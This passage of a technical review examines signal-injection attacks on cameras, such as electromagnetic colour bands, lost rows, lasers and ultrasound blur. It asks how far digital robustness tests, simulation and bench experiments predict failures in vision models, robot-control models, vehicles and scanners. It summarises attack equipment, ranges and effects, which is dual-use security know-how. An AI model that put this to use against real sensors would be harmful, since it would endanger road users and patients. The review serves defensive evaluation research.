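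Measurements of real frames also show large changes. In their 2024 simulation study, Zhang and colleagues photographed 100 pictures on a monitor with and without electromagnetic interference. Two clean raw frames of the same picture had an average structural similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for a clean frame and an injected one. Structural similarity can't be converted into a norm, but the drop shows that the interference changed the frames far more than ordinary camera noise did.

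A change can have a large norm and still be hard to see. When a CMOS camera loses a row, the rows below it move up by one. If the picture contains a single sharp horizontal edge between black and white across its full width, this shift alone changes 672 values by the full range, giving an L2 norm of 25.9. A person would probably not notice that the edge had moved by one pixel.

A test that makes larger changes to an image doesn't necessarily cover injected signals either. Random noise of strength 70, the strongest in *Lost in Fog*, would have an L2 size of about 107 in a 224 by 224 image, before the software cuts off values below black or above white. That is more than twice the size of the 22-row change, but random noise will practically never form a clean set of horizontal bands. A model can therefore pass many noise trials without being tested on anything like an injected stripe.

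### The clean image at the centre of the set

Every perturbation set is defined around a clean image. In a laboratory that image is a file, but in a car under attack it is the frame the camera would have delivered without interference, which nobody has.

A certificate can still help in principle. Suppose a system certifies the frame it receives with a radius R. If the attack changed the finished image by less than R, the clean frame lies within R of the received one, so the model would have given it the same answer. But the received frame doesn't show how large the change was. Even when the change is smaller than R, the certificate guarantees only that the two answers match, so if the model would have misread the clean frame, it will misread the injected one too.

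The camera's processing makes the size of the change harder to predict. Suppose added light in one corner causes the automatic exposure to darken the whole picture by 10%. A pixel that the added light never reached would drop from 200 to 180, a change of 20 levels, which is five times a limit of 4.

Gamma correction can also enlarge a disturbance. A common curve raises each value to the power of 1/2.2. If interference raises a very dark value from 0.01 to 0.02, the finished value rises from about 0.123 to 0.169. That change of 0.046 is almost three times the limit of 4/255. Near white, the same curve would roughly halve a change of 0.01. A disturbance that is small at the sensor can be outside the set when it reaches the model, so the evaluator has to measure it after the ISP.

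### Where digital and injected attacks overlap

Evaluators of driving systems have tended to treat pixel-level changes as purely digital. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a benchmark of dangerous driving scenarios, includes digital, physical and backdoor attacks. It describes changing individual pixels as infeasible in a physical attack, and its physical category consists of patches and camouflage on objects. Signal injection doesn't fit well in either the digital or the physical category, because it physically alters the picture without altering the objects.

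Work on CCD cameras challenges the assumption that physical attackers can't control pixels. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 rainbow study, list *MagShadow* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) among the experiments that achieved fine control over CCD images through electromagnetic interference. Liu, Lin and colleagues present it as a way to create physical adversarial examples, so it belongs to both the signal injection and adversarial example classes.

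The optimised stripes in *CamPI* are another overlap. The researchers optimised them both with and without knowledge of the vision model's internals, and tested them on seven image classifiers in simulation before doing physical experiments.

This overlap makes digital tests more relevant. Their usual threat model is an attacker who controls pixels directly, which seems unrealistic for a sealed camera. It becomes more realistic the more precisely an attacker can control the sensor's output. On most CMOS cameras, however, attackers have so far had much coarser control.

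### Whether robustness carries over

If most injected frames lie outside the set, the value of a digital test depends on whether robustness to one kind of change helps with another. Researchers have studied this since at least 2019, mainly with changes made in software.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to small L-infinity changes, which can alter every value slightly, can conflict with robustness to shifts and rotations. In their simplified task, a model can use one strong clue in a known position or many weak clues spread across the image. The strong clue survives small changes to every value, but a slight shift or rotation can hide it among the others. A model that relies on the weak clues can ignore this movement, but small changes to every value can overwhelm those clues. The two kinds of robustness are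 therefore nearly mutually exclusive in this task. Real images are more complicated, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible, but not how often one occurs.

The result is relevant to lost rows, which move part of the picture as well as changing its colours. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found a similar conflict in experiments with photographs. They trained models against five types of attack, then tested them against 32 combinations of attack type and size. The five types were three limited by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, one based on JPEG compression, and one that bends the picture, called elastic deformation.

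Training against strong elastic deformation improved accuracy on strongly deformed images but reduced it against all the other perturbation types. Some robustness carried over between other types. L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training against L-infinity attacks, but higher accuracy against everything else. Kang and colleagues also warn that testing at a single perturbation size can be misleading about how well robustness transfers.

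More recent results are still mixed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an image classifier on blurred or noisy photographs. Training on the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but hardly changed its accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise likewise did little for accuracy on blurred images. The researchers call this adversarial training, but they used fixed corruptions and did not search for the worst case.

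*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It includes 7,200 measurements across six collections of images, using image classifiers trained against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. The measurements cover accuracy on clean images, three types of adversarial attack and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. After the longest full training, rankings on different tests had an average correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The correlation was 0.85 for large models and 0.61 for small ones.

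These two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Gao and colleagues changed the training of one model and found that the benefit was specific. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared many models, and a model with a better design or initial training may do well on every test. A high correlation between tests can therefore help an evaluator choose between models, but it does not show that more adversarial training would protect any of them against a new kind of change. The average correlation also ignores the sign of each correlation and includes accuracy on clean images as one of the tests.

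Some methods do seem to improve robustness more broadly. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines several separately trained learners into one model, outperformed other forms of adversarial training on corruptions that none of the models had seen in training. But *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses a trade-off in which adversarial training makes a model less reliable when the data change. This can happen when the model relies on a spurious feature, a clue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

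Robustness can also fail when the same kind of change becomes larger. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested a model that stands in for a human reader when researchers compare CT scanner settings. Adversarial training stopped almost all attacks up to a size of about 0.01. The adversarially trained model did no better than the original against attacks larger than about 0.2.

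A model that passes separate tests for two changes may still fail when both occur together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) found that adding noise to an image consistently made adversarial patches more effective. Impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, had the worst effect. Electromagnetic interference can also leave noisy dots in a picture, although the study added its noise in software.

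### From a digital result to a physical one

All of these comparisons stay within software. An experiment with voting machines shows what can happen when a physical step comes between the attack and the model. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) trained four models to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. They attacked the models with digitally altered bubbles, then printed and scanned them and tested the models again. They printed 144,000 examples across all settings.

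The table shows the share of bubbles that each model still read correctly under three of the six attacks. The researchers asked six election security experts to choose changes small enough to escape notice.

| Model | L-infinity: digital → printed | L1: digital → printed | L2: digital → printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
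| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

A score near 50% often means that a model misread every example of one class, for instance by counting all blank bubbles as filled. Under the L-infinity attack, SVM and CaiT looked more robust in the digital test because they read half of the bubbles correctly, while the other two models read none correctly. After printing and scanning, SVM and CaiT did worse than the other two, so an election official who chose a model by its digital score would have picked one of the worse two.

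The altered marks were on the paper and the scanner recorded them, so this is not sensor-level injection. The scanned images also went through a noise-removal program, so the difference reflects both that program and the printing. Even so, the result shows that a digital score can be misleading in both directions, since a model that fails a digital test may still resist a physical attack, and one that passes may not.

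Kamal and colleagues also checked whether the attacks that printing reproduced most accurately were the most effective. None of their three measures of similarity between the digital and printed changes was strongly related to an attack's success. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the physical attack that best reproduces a digital example is the most effective.

### How much a pass is worth

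A pass is evidence about injection if models that can withstand the injected signal are more likely to pass than models that can't. Suppose that 20% of the available models can withstand a certain signal. If 60% of these pass a digital test, and 40% of the others also pass, the probability that a model with a pass can withstand the signal is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 27%.

The pass raised the probability from 20% to 27%. A pass would be no evidence only if both groups passed at the same rate, which would leave the probability at 20%. If the weaker models passed more often, as the ballot experiment suggests is possible, a pass would lower the probability.

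The real rates for injected signals are largely unknown. To estimate them, researchers would need to test many models with known digital robustness scores on the same injected frames. The main experiments with electromagnetic interference instead tested standard detectors, which weren't trained to resist adversarial examples. The infrared experiment in *Invisible Reflections* came closer by testing a certified defence, which failed in many cases.

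There is some direct evidence that training helps when it includes the right kind of damage. In the simulation study, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three object detectors on either clean images or images with simulated coloured bands, then measured their mAP@0.5:0.95 on new images with simulated bands.

| Detector | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on clean images | After fine-tuning on banded images |
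|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| YOLOX | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Training on banded images improved all three detectors, while more training on clean images made two of them worse. The gains were modest, and DETR still scored well below the 0.35 it had reached on clean images before fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include training against small L-infinity or L2 changes, so it can't show whether a model that passes the usual digital test would also do better on the bands.

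## Testing by replay, by simulation and on the bench

An evaluator can test a vision model against injected signals in three ways. Replay feeds the model frames recorded from a camera under interference. Simulation alters clean images in software to imitate the damage. A bench test applies real interference to a real camera in a laboratory. Replay and simulation are easier to repeat, but they leave out much of what happens inside a camera under attack. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked four robot-control models both in simulation and on a real robot arm. Three of the models often did well in simulation but together succeeded in only 12 of 180 trials with real interference to the cameras.

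### What each test leaves out

A camera reacts to interference, and so does the machine it steers. The three tests capture these reactions to different degrees.

| What may affect the result | Replay | Simulation | Bench test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing across frames | Included if the recording is a video | Often missing, because the software alters each frame separately | Included |
| Exposure control | As it responded during the recording | Usually missing | Included |
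| ISP reactions | As they occurred in the recorded camera | Simplified or missing | Included |
| Dropped frames | Included only if the recording keeps the gaps | Usually missing | Included |
| Differences between cameras | Limited to the recorded cameras | Possible, with a separate model of each camera | Limited to the cameras in the laboratory |
| Effects of the model's own actions | Missing | Included if the simulator draws new frames as the machine moves | Included if the machine can move |

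These omissions can change a result completely. Domeke and colleagues found that pulses of added light made some cameras' pictures darker, whereas software that adds light to a stored image can only brighten it. A test on stored images also misses dropped frames, because it supplies every frame on time. If a camera delivers 30 frames per second and loses 15 in a row, the model works with a view that is half a second old.

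A result for one camera may not hold for another, even with the same vision model. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes altered images that fooled a classifier when processed by one camera's ISP but not when processed by other ISPs.

In a replay, the model's actions also have no effect on its later inputs. Suppose a corrupted frame makes a robot arm move a centimetre too far to the left. In a real trial, the next frame shows the arm in its new position, and the model may correct the error or add to it, but in a replay the next frame shows the arm wherever it was during the recording. Engineers call a test closed-loop if the model's actions change its later inputs, and open-loop if they don't.

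Research on self-driving vehicles has examined these problems in most detail. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. A simulation can hide failures that occur in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which creates false alarms. Only 61 of the studies reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. The rest can't show whether more realistic images make test results more reliable.

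How realistic a simulation needs to be depends on its purpose. Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, thought a simulation might be good enough for testing a vehicle's planning but not for testing sensor effects or hardware timing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that robot simulators often idealise sensors, for example by ignoring delays.

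*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared matching scenarios for a small self-driving vehicle on indoor tracks, run in four ways: entirely in software, with a real vehicle that received simulated sensor data, with virtual objects added to a real vehicle's sensor data, and with everything real. Differences in what the vehicle perceived affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data came closest to reproducing the failures seen in the fully real tests.

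That mixed method has a weakness when used to test signal injection, because the software adds virtual objects after the camera has delivered the picture. A virtual pedestrian would stay sharp and correctly coloured even if interference corrupted everything around it.

A bench test shows how the camera reacts but doesn't reproduce all the conditions of use. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2024) points out that researchers often overlook the difficulty of aiming at a sensor on a moving vehicle. A bench test also covers only the signals that researchers try, and Xiao and colleagues describe the possible combinations as virtually infinite.

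### Small collections of recorded frames

Real interference is slow to record. In their 2024 simulation study, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 96 seconds per real picture because they had to set up the interference for each one. Their software produced a simulated picture in 0.49 seconds. Collections of real frames therefore tend to be small. The rainbow study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, covers 93 scenes.

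The choice of frames also limits what a replay can show. For their 2026 detection paper, Zhang and colleagues collected 90 street scenes under interference and confirmed that at least one of three object detectors made an error on each. That selection is reasonable for developing software that recognises harmful interference, but it can't show how often interference causes errors, because it leaves out frames that all three detectors handled correctly.

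Some researchers reuse a few recordings by overlaying them on other images, as Köhler and colleagues did with laser stripes. They recorded the stripes at several exposure times to imitate a camera in different lighting. They found that most of their settings didn't trigger automatic exposure or focus, but couldn't rule out such adjustments with other cameras or scenes.

Overlaying finished pictures can also get the brightness wrong. Suppose the scene and a laser each supply 0.2 of the light that would saturate a pixel. The sensor records 0.4, which a common gamma curve turns into a finished value of 0.66. But in separate finished pictures of the scene and the laser, the pixel would have a value of 0.48 in each, and adding them gives 0.96, which is almost white.

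### A software model of lost rows

*Modeling Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Camera-based Smart Systems* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024; later revised) was an early attempt to simulate electromagnetic damage to images in software and train vision models on the result. To imitate the loss of rows between a CMOS sensor and its processor, the software deletes chosen rows from a raw image, moves the rows below them up, fills the space at the bottom and then reconstructs the colours.

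For example, if the software deletes rows 100, 200, 300 and 400, false colours cover rows 100 to 198 and rows 298 to 396 of the new picture. The second band starts at row 298 because the first two deletions moved everything below them up by two rows.

To check the model, Zhang and colleagues used their photographs of 100 pictures on a monitor, where real interference had left an average of 3, 6 or 15 bands. They compared each damaged frame with a clean one to find the missing rows, then deleted the same rows in software. The table gives the average structural similarity.

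| Frames compared | Raw images | After colour reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two clean frames | About 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Real damage and simulated damage, same rows | About 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Real damage and simulated damage, random rows | About 0.5 | 0.67 |

The close match for the same rows supports the researchers' explanation of how the bands arise. It doesn't show that the software can predict an attack, because the researchers had to find the missing rows in the damaged frame first. They acknowledge that the model can't calculate which rows a given signal would remove.

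The match was weaker after colour reconstruction. In the original version of the paper, the researchers attribute this to noise that the interference leaves in the raw image and reconstruction then amplifies. They also used a simplified ISP, without the white balance, noise reduction and compression of a real camera.

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of 11 object detectors on real and simulated images and found no significant difference. The lowest p-value was 0.094, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. This doesn't show that the simulated images are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, as they describe them, because scores vary widely between detectors and a comparison of only 11 could easily miss a moderate difference.

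Liao and colleagues built a simpler simulation that swaps colours in finished pictures and doesn't need raw data. In a similar check, they compared it with 300 real frames from the earlier study and found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.373 to 0.950. The details this simulation leaves out may matter little to object detectors, or these checks may be too insensitive to reveal the difference.

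The fast software let Zhang and colleagues test many more tasks than they could have on a bench. The bands reduced performance by 16% to 31% in image classification, 6% to 22% in face recognition, 19% to 51% in object detection and 10% to 53% in outlining individual objects. Distance estimates worsened by at most 1%, though the scoring method may hide some errors. For these tests, the researchers first had to convert finished pictures to raw data. The original version reports that this conversion alone typically reduced performance by 5% to 20%.

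Fine-tuning on simulated bands improved all three detectors in the study. The recovery of "up to 91%" of performance claimed in the original version is the score on banded images after fine-tuning, as a share of the score on clean images. At an overlap threshold of 0.75, YOLOX scored 0.47 on clean images and 0.37 on banded ones, or 79% of its clean score, before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the banded score to 0.43, which is 91% of the clean score but recovers only 0.06 of the 0.10 lost to the bands.

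Zhang and colleagues also had real damaged frames, but they don't report how the fine-tuned detectors performed on them and leave that to later work.

The 2024 model also can't produce the rainbow bands of the 2025 study, because these appear without any lost rows, and a simulator can only include effects that are already known.

Newer simulators can imitate individual cameras more closely. *VisionSIM* (2026) lets researchers match the raw output of a particular device, including its noise and typical faults, and pass one simulated scene through many sensor settings. So far, though, its studies have all been open-loop.

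### Simulated attacks on robots

In *Phantom Menace*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models in a closed loop: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, pi0 and pi0-fast. They used LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. LIBERO has four task suites. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects the robot handles, Goal varies the instruction, and Long contains tasks with many steps.

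The researchers simulated six attacks on cameras, each at three strengths. They imitated a blinding laser, a projected image, laser stripes, electromagnetic colour bands, electromagnetic truncation (where part of the frame goes missing) and ultrasound blur. They also simulated two attacks on the microphone that receives the robot's instructions.

The simulator renders new frames as the arm moves, but the attack software alters each frame separately, using a fixed procedure. Medium truncation deletes a fifth of the rows, closes the gap and fills the leftover space by repeating the bottom fifth of the same frame. In a real camera, that space can contain rows from a different frame.

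The recipe for colour bands is also approximate. It sets red and blue to 2.5 times the old green value, and green to 50 less than the average of the old red and blue values. This turns a grey road with red, green and blue values of 100 vivid purple, with values of 250, 50 and 250. But on the colour chart in *GlitchHiker*, grey patches kept their colour inside real bands.

OpenVLA was by far the most fragile of the four models. Without interference it completed 54% to 88% of tasks, depending on the suite, but even weak blur reduced this to between 2% and 11%. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 90% to 99% of tasks under strong colour bands.

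A higher "strength" didn't always do more harm. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA completed 34.8% of tasks with 12 colour bands but 45.0% with 16.

Some of this robustness may come from the tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that pi0 and pi0-fast may have memorised which actions go with which scenes and instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which altered LIBERO tasks in seven ways, likewise suggests that VLA models may take cues from the scene and rely less on the instruction than expected. A model that has memorised the right movement for a familiar scene could complete the task even with a badly damaged picture, but might fail if the objects were moved.

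### The same models on a real arm

For the physical tests, the researchers used a robot arm with one camera facing the tabletop and another on the gripper. They fine-tuned the models on one hour of block pick-and-place demonstrations, then ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack. The table compares the results with those of the strongest simulated attacks. Each percentage range runs from the worst to the best of the four LIBERO suites, and the figure after the arrow is the number of successes in ten physical trials.

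| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54–88% → 5 | 95–98% → 8 | 85–99% → 10 | 60–97% → 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0% → 0 | 6–88% → 0 | 24–78% → 0 | 36–85% → 0 |
| Projected image | 11–67% → 0 | 81–98% → 1 | 77–98% → 1 | 59–98% → 0 |
| Colour bands | 16–65% → 0 | 90–99% → 0 | 81–99% → 6 | 54–99% → 0 |
| Truncation | 0–8% → 0 | 27–96% → 0 | 45–95% → 0 | 48–95% → 0 |
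| Laser stripes | 0–12% → 0 | 52–95% → 0 | 40–96% → 3 | 51–94% → 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% → 0 | 9–91% → 0 | 31–83% → 1 | 41–96% → 0 |

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment" between the physical and simulated results, but the success rates under the camera attacks are very different. Under medium truncation, pi0 completed between 61% and 96% of simulated tasks but failed all ten real trials. OpenVLA-OFT completed 81% to 98% of tasks under strong simulated projection but succeeded in only one of ten real trials.

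Ten trials can't establish a precise success rate. If a robot's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that it fails all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%.

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. For one success in ten, the bound is about 39%. The true rates could therefore be well above zero, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest differences. If pi0's true success rate under truncation were 61%, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 1 in 12,000.

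Larger experiments are feasible. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports 50 trials per condition on a real robot arm, in which a printed patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. If none of 50 trials succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 6%.

The physical and simulated results agree in some respects. The real attacks stopped robots from completing tasks, as the simulation had predicted for many cases. The order of severity was also similar for pi0. The model had most of its successes under colour bands and laser stripes, which Lu and colleagues class as less severe, and none under truncation or the blinding laser.

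Simulated and real results matched better for the microphone attacks. With a false voice command added, OpenVLA-OFT completed at most 7% of tasks in simulation and none of the ten real trials. Under the same attack, pi0 completed 57% to 92% of tasks in simulation and pi0-fast completed 64% to 98%, and each completed nine of ten real trials. One likely reason is that software converts speech to text before the model receives it, so the model can get almost the same words in both tests, whereas a damaged picture may differ in every pixel.

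The comparison for cameras has several confounds, which are other differences between the two tests that could explain the results:

- **The tasks differ.** The real robots moved blocks, while the simulated ones performed a range of household tasks, perhaps partly from memory.
- **The models differ.** The researchers fine-tuned them again for the real arm, on only an hour of data. Both pi0 and pi0-fast then succeeded in all ten trials without interference, but a model can learn a task well enough for clean pictures and still be easy to disrupt.
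- **The strength may differ.** Lu and colleagues chose the physical attack settings by searching in simulation, but they report no measurements of how closely the real frames matched the simulated ones. The real damage may have been worse than the "strong" setting.

These confounds make it impossible to say how much of the gap comes from poor imitation of the camera. They matter less to someone deciding whether to rely on a pass in simulation, because companies deploying robots also normally face new tasks, brief retraining and uncertain attack strength. On this evidence, a high score in simulation gives little assurance that a robot will withstand the real attack, even when the simulation was designed to imitate it.

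Simulation may also overstate the harm an attack would do on hardware. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that smoothing of a real arm's movements and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for wrong decisions. In *Phantom Menace*, the attacks that almost disabled OpenVLA in simulation also stopped it on the real arm, but so did every other attack on its camera. The study therefore provides little evidence of how reliably failure in simulation predicts failure on hardware.

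### Training on the simulated attacks

Lu and colleagues also tried to make the models more robust. They trained each one on clean data, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained simulated camera attacks. They randomized the type and strength of each attack.

They report an average loss of about 3% on clean data. The loss appears smaller in their published success rates, at about 1.4 percentage points across all models and suites. OpenVLA lost 2.9 points on average and pi0 lost 2.4, mostly because pi0 fell from 85.2% to 77.4% on the Long suite. The average for pi0-fast rose slightly.

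OpenVLA had the most to gain. The table shows its success rates under medium attacks before and after the extra training.

| Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding laser | 68.2% → 78.8% | 61.0% → 84.0% | 64.4% → 76.6% | 16.4% → 42.2% |
| Projected image | 59.4% → 66.2% | 70.0% → 74.4% | 26.4% → 28.4% | 14.0% → 11.8% |
| Colour bands | 34.8% → 72.0% | 62.8% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 63.6% | 19.4% → 34.8% |
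| Truncation | 4.6% → 35.6% | 0.6% → 3.4% | 11.6% → 23.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Laser stripes | 44.6% → 82.0% | 34.0% → 85.2% | 17.4% → 69.2% | 1.6% → 36.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.2% → 56.8% | 0% → 66.6% | 0% → 46.2% | 0% → 8.0% |

The benefit depended heavily on the type of damage. On the Object suite, training raised OpenVLA's success rate under blur from 0% to 66.6%, but under truncation only from 0.6% to 3.4%. This may be because blur spreads detail over neighbouring pixels, while truncation removes part of the picture and moves much of the rest. A robot that relies on positions in the picture would reach for the wrong place.

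The better models gained most where they had been weak. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 36.2% to 92.2% under blur on the Long suite, and from 45.0% to 79.8% under truncation.

Lu and colleagues describe this as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances, meaning ones unlike the training data. The disturbances are unlike the original clean data, but the extra training included all six types of attack used in testing, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against an unfamiliar type. Researchers could measure that by training a model on five types and testing it on the sixth, or by testing it on a type that the simulator lacks, such as the rainbow bands.

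They also report results for the retrained models only in simulation. The original models' simulated scores matched the physical trials poorly, so the gains might be much smaller on a real arm.

Another approach repairs the picture and leaves the robot's model unchanged. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) trains a separate model to reconstruct a clean frame from a corrupted one. Under severe damage such as noise and dead pixels, the repair model kept VLA models close to their normal success rates on LIBERO and Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks. This avoids expensive retraining of the VLA model, but the repair model also learns from examples of damage, so it needs the same tests on unfamiliar types of damage and on real cameras.

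## From a corrupted frame to harm, in vehicles and in scanners

A misread frame rarely does harm by itself. An attacker must first get a signal into the sensor outside a laboratory. The resulting error must then get through the rest of the machine's software and occur at a moment when it changes a decision. In vehicles, object tracking and other sensors keep many errors from having an effect but make some worse. Scanners often have fewer such safeguards, but it is harder for an attacker to get near them, and a person can often repeat the scan.

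### How practical the attacks are

In their survey for the 2026 NDSS conference, Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks on many kinds of sensor, including cameras. They considered how much the attacker must know about the sensor, the longest range demonstrated, and the cost and size of the equipment.

| Signal | Knowledge of the sensor | Range shown | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong light that saturates an optical sensor | Little | Often more than 10 m | Often cheap and portable |
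| Sound that disturbs a motion sensor | Detailed | Up to about 8 m | Moderate or low cost, often bulky |
| Electromagnetic waves through the air | Detailed | Often 1 m or less, with a few exceptions | Mostly expensive and bulky |
| Electromagnetic interference along a cable | Detailed | From a few metres to more than 10 m | Varies widely |

Attacks with light require the least knowledge of the target because all optical sensors saturate. But keeping a beam on a small, distant sensor usually requires a fixed mount, which makes the equipment less portable. Radiated electromagnetic attacks have a short range partly because the attacker has to aim at a particular component.

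Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose threat models that favour the attacker, which can make an attack look more practical than it is. But the equipment needed may get smaller. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a device the size of a credit card, placed close to a car's camera, was enough for an attack.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using signal injection against a vehicle or scanner in everyday use. Xiao and colleagues mention factory explosions, plane crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots, all of which investigators or reporters linked to wrong sensor readings, but they don't present any as attacks. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because interference may leave no physical trace and an investigator without the stored frames could easily attribute the error to a fault.

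Ordinary light can also cause problems without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how the flashing lights of a parked police car or ambulance affect driver-assistance systems in the dark. If the system detects the parked vehicle late or not at all and the driver is distracted, the car may hit that vehicle. An attacker could also switch on such lights deliberately.

### When a missed object matters

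*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two gaps between an attack on a vision model and harm on the road. The first is between the pixel changes that fool a model and what an attacker can physically produce. The second is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour.

Distance explains much of the second gap. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with deceleration a needs a stopping distance of

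v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop. Suppose its detector misses a stationary vehicle for one second. If the error starts 80 metres away, the car still has about 63 metres to stop. If it starts 30 metres away, only about 13 metres remain, which is not enough even if the brakes act immediately. A test that counts missed frames would score the two cases equally.

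Shen and colleagues compared how attacks on stop-sign detection affected the detector and the whole driving system, using 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The two sets of results often contradicted each other. High success rates against a detector, such as those reported for coloured bands or blur, therefore can't be read as crash rates.

### The error-propagation graph

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers and traced how each attack's errors spread through a vehicle, using what they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Its nodes are physical attacks, errors inside the system, and consequences such as braking or a collision. An arrow connects two nodes if one can cause the other, and is labeled with the condition under which this happens.

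Each node also has coarse labels. "Precision" is how well the attacker controls the error, "continuity" is how reliably it recurs from frame to frame, and "intensity" is how far it exceeds an ordinary fault. Another label gives the distance between the vehicle and the false or missing object. A path that ends in sudden braking or a collision normally requires an error close to a moving vehicle.

The paths for attacks on cameras show how much these conditions differ:

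| Attack | Error in the vehicle | Condition for it to continue | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound blurs the picture | A false object | The camera dominates the combined sensor result | Braking or another wrong manoeuvre |
| A laser discolours a traffic light | The wrong signal | The vehicle is at a traffic light | A traffic violation |
| Sound activates a printed patch | A misread sign | The situation is suitable and there is no map data | A traffic violation |
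| Strong light distorts the picture | Wrong distance estimates | The error is large and lasts for several frames | Braking or drifting |

Lidar or radar can show that a car detected by the camera isn't there, but neither can detect the colour of a traffic light. A stored map can supply a speed limit or the position of a stop sign, but not the current colour of a light. A vehicle with many sensors may therefore still depend on its camera alone to recognise traffic signals.

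Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences, and 15 other specialists gave feedback. The graphs are still structured judgements and give no probabilities, so two paths that look alike may differ greatly in how often they occur. The graphs also assume a vehicle with separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, which leaves out end-to-end driving models such as Alpamayo R1. These models may have no separate tracker to catch an error.

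### Errors over several frames

A tracker links the detections in successive frames and usually keeps an object for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose it drops an object after five misses in a row. If an attack hides the object in 60% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding it in all of the next five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

If an attack hides an object in 95% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the object in five consecutive frames is about 77%. Real injected errors often persist across frames, so the frames aren't independent, and an attack with a modest average success rate may still produce a long run of misses. Most published success rates don't show how long such runs last.

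Once the tracker has accepted a false object, the same memory can preserve it for several frames in which the detector reports nothing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues therefore allow tracking to raise an error's continuity from medium to high.

Prediction can enlarge an error further. If interference makes a parked car appear to move sideways by half a metre in half a second, its apparent speed is one metre per second. A simple forecast would put it three metres further over after three seconds, possibly in the vehicle's lane. The vehicle may then brake for a collision that isn't going to happen.

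This is difficult in practice because the error has to stay consistent. In one study that Zhang, Luo and colleagues review, sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one. Real driving software also has safeguards that simplified research systems lack. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. The parked car in the example might therefore have no effect.

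Commercial cars can have a longer memory for traffic signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that once such a system has detected a sign, it commonly remembers the sign until the car has passed it or otherwise no longer needs it. To hide a sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false one, it needs to succeed only once. If there are n independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

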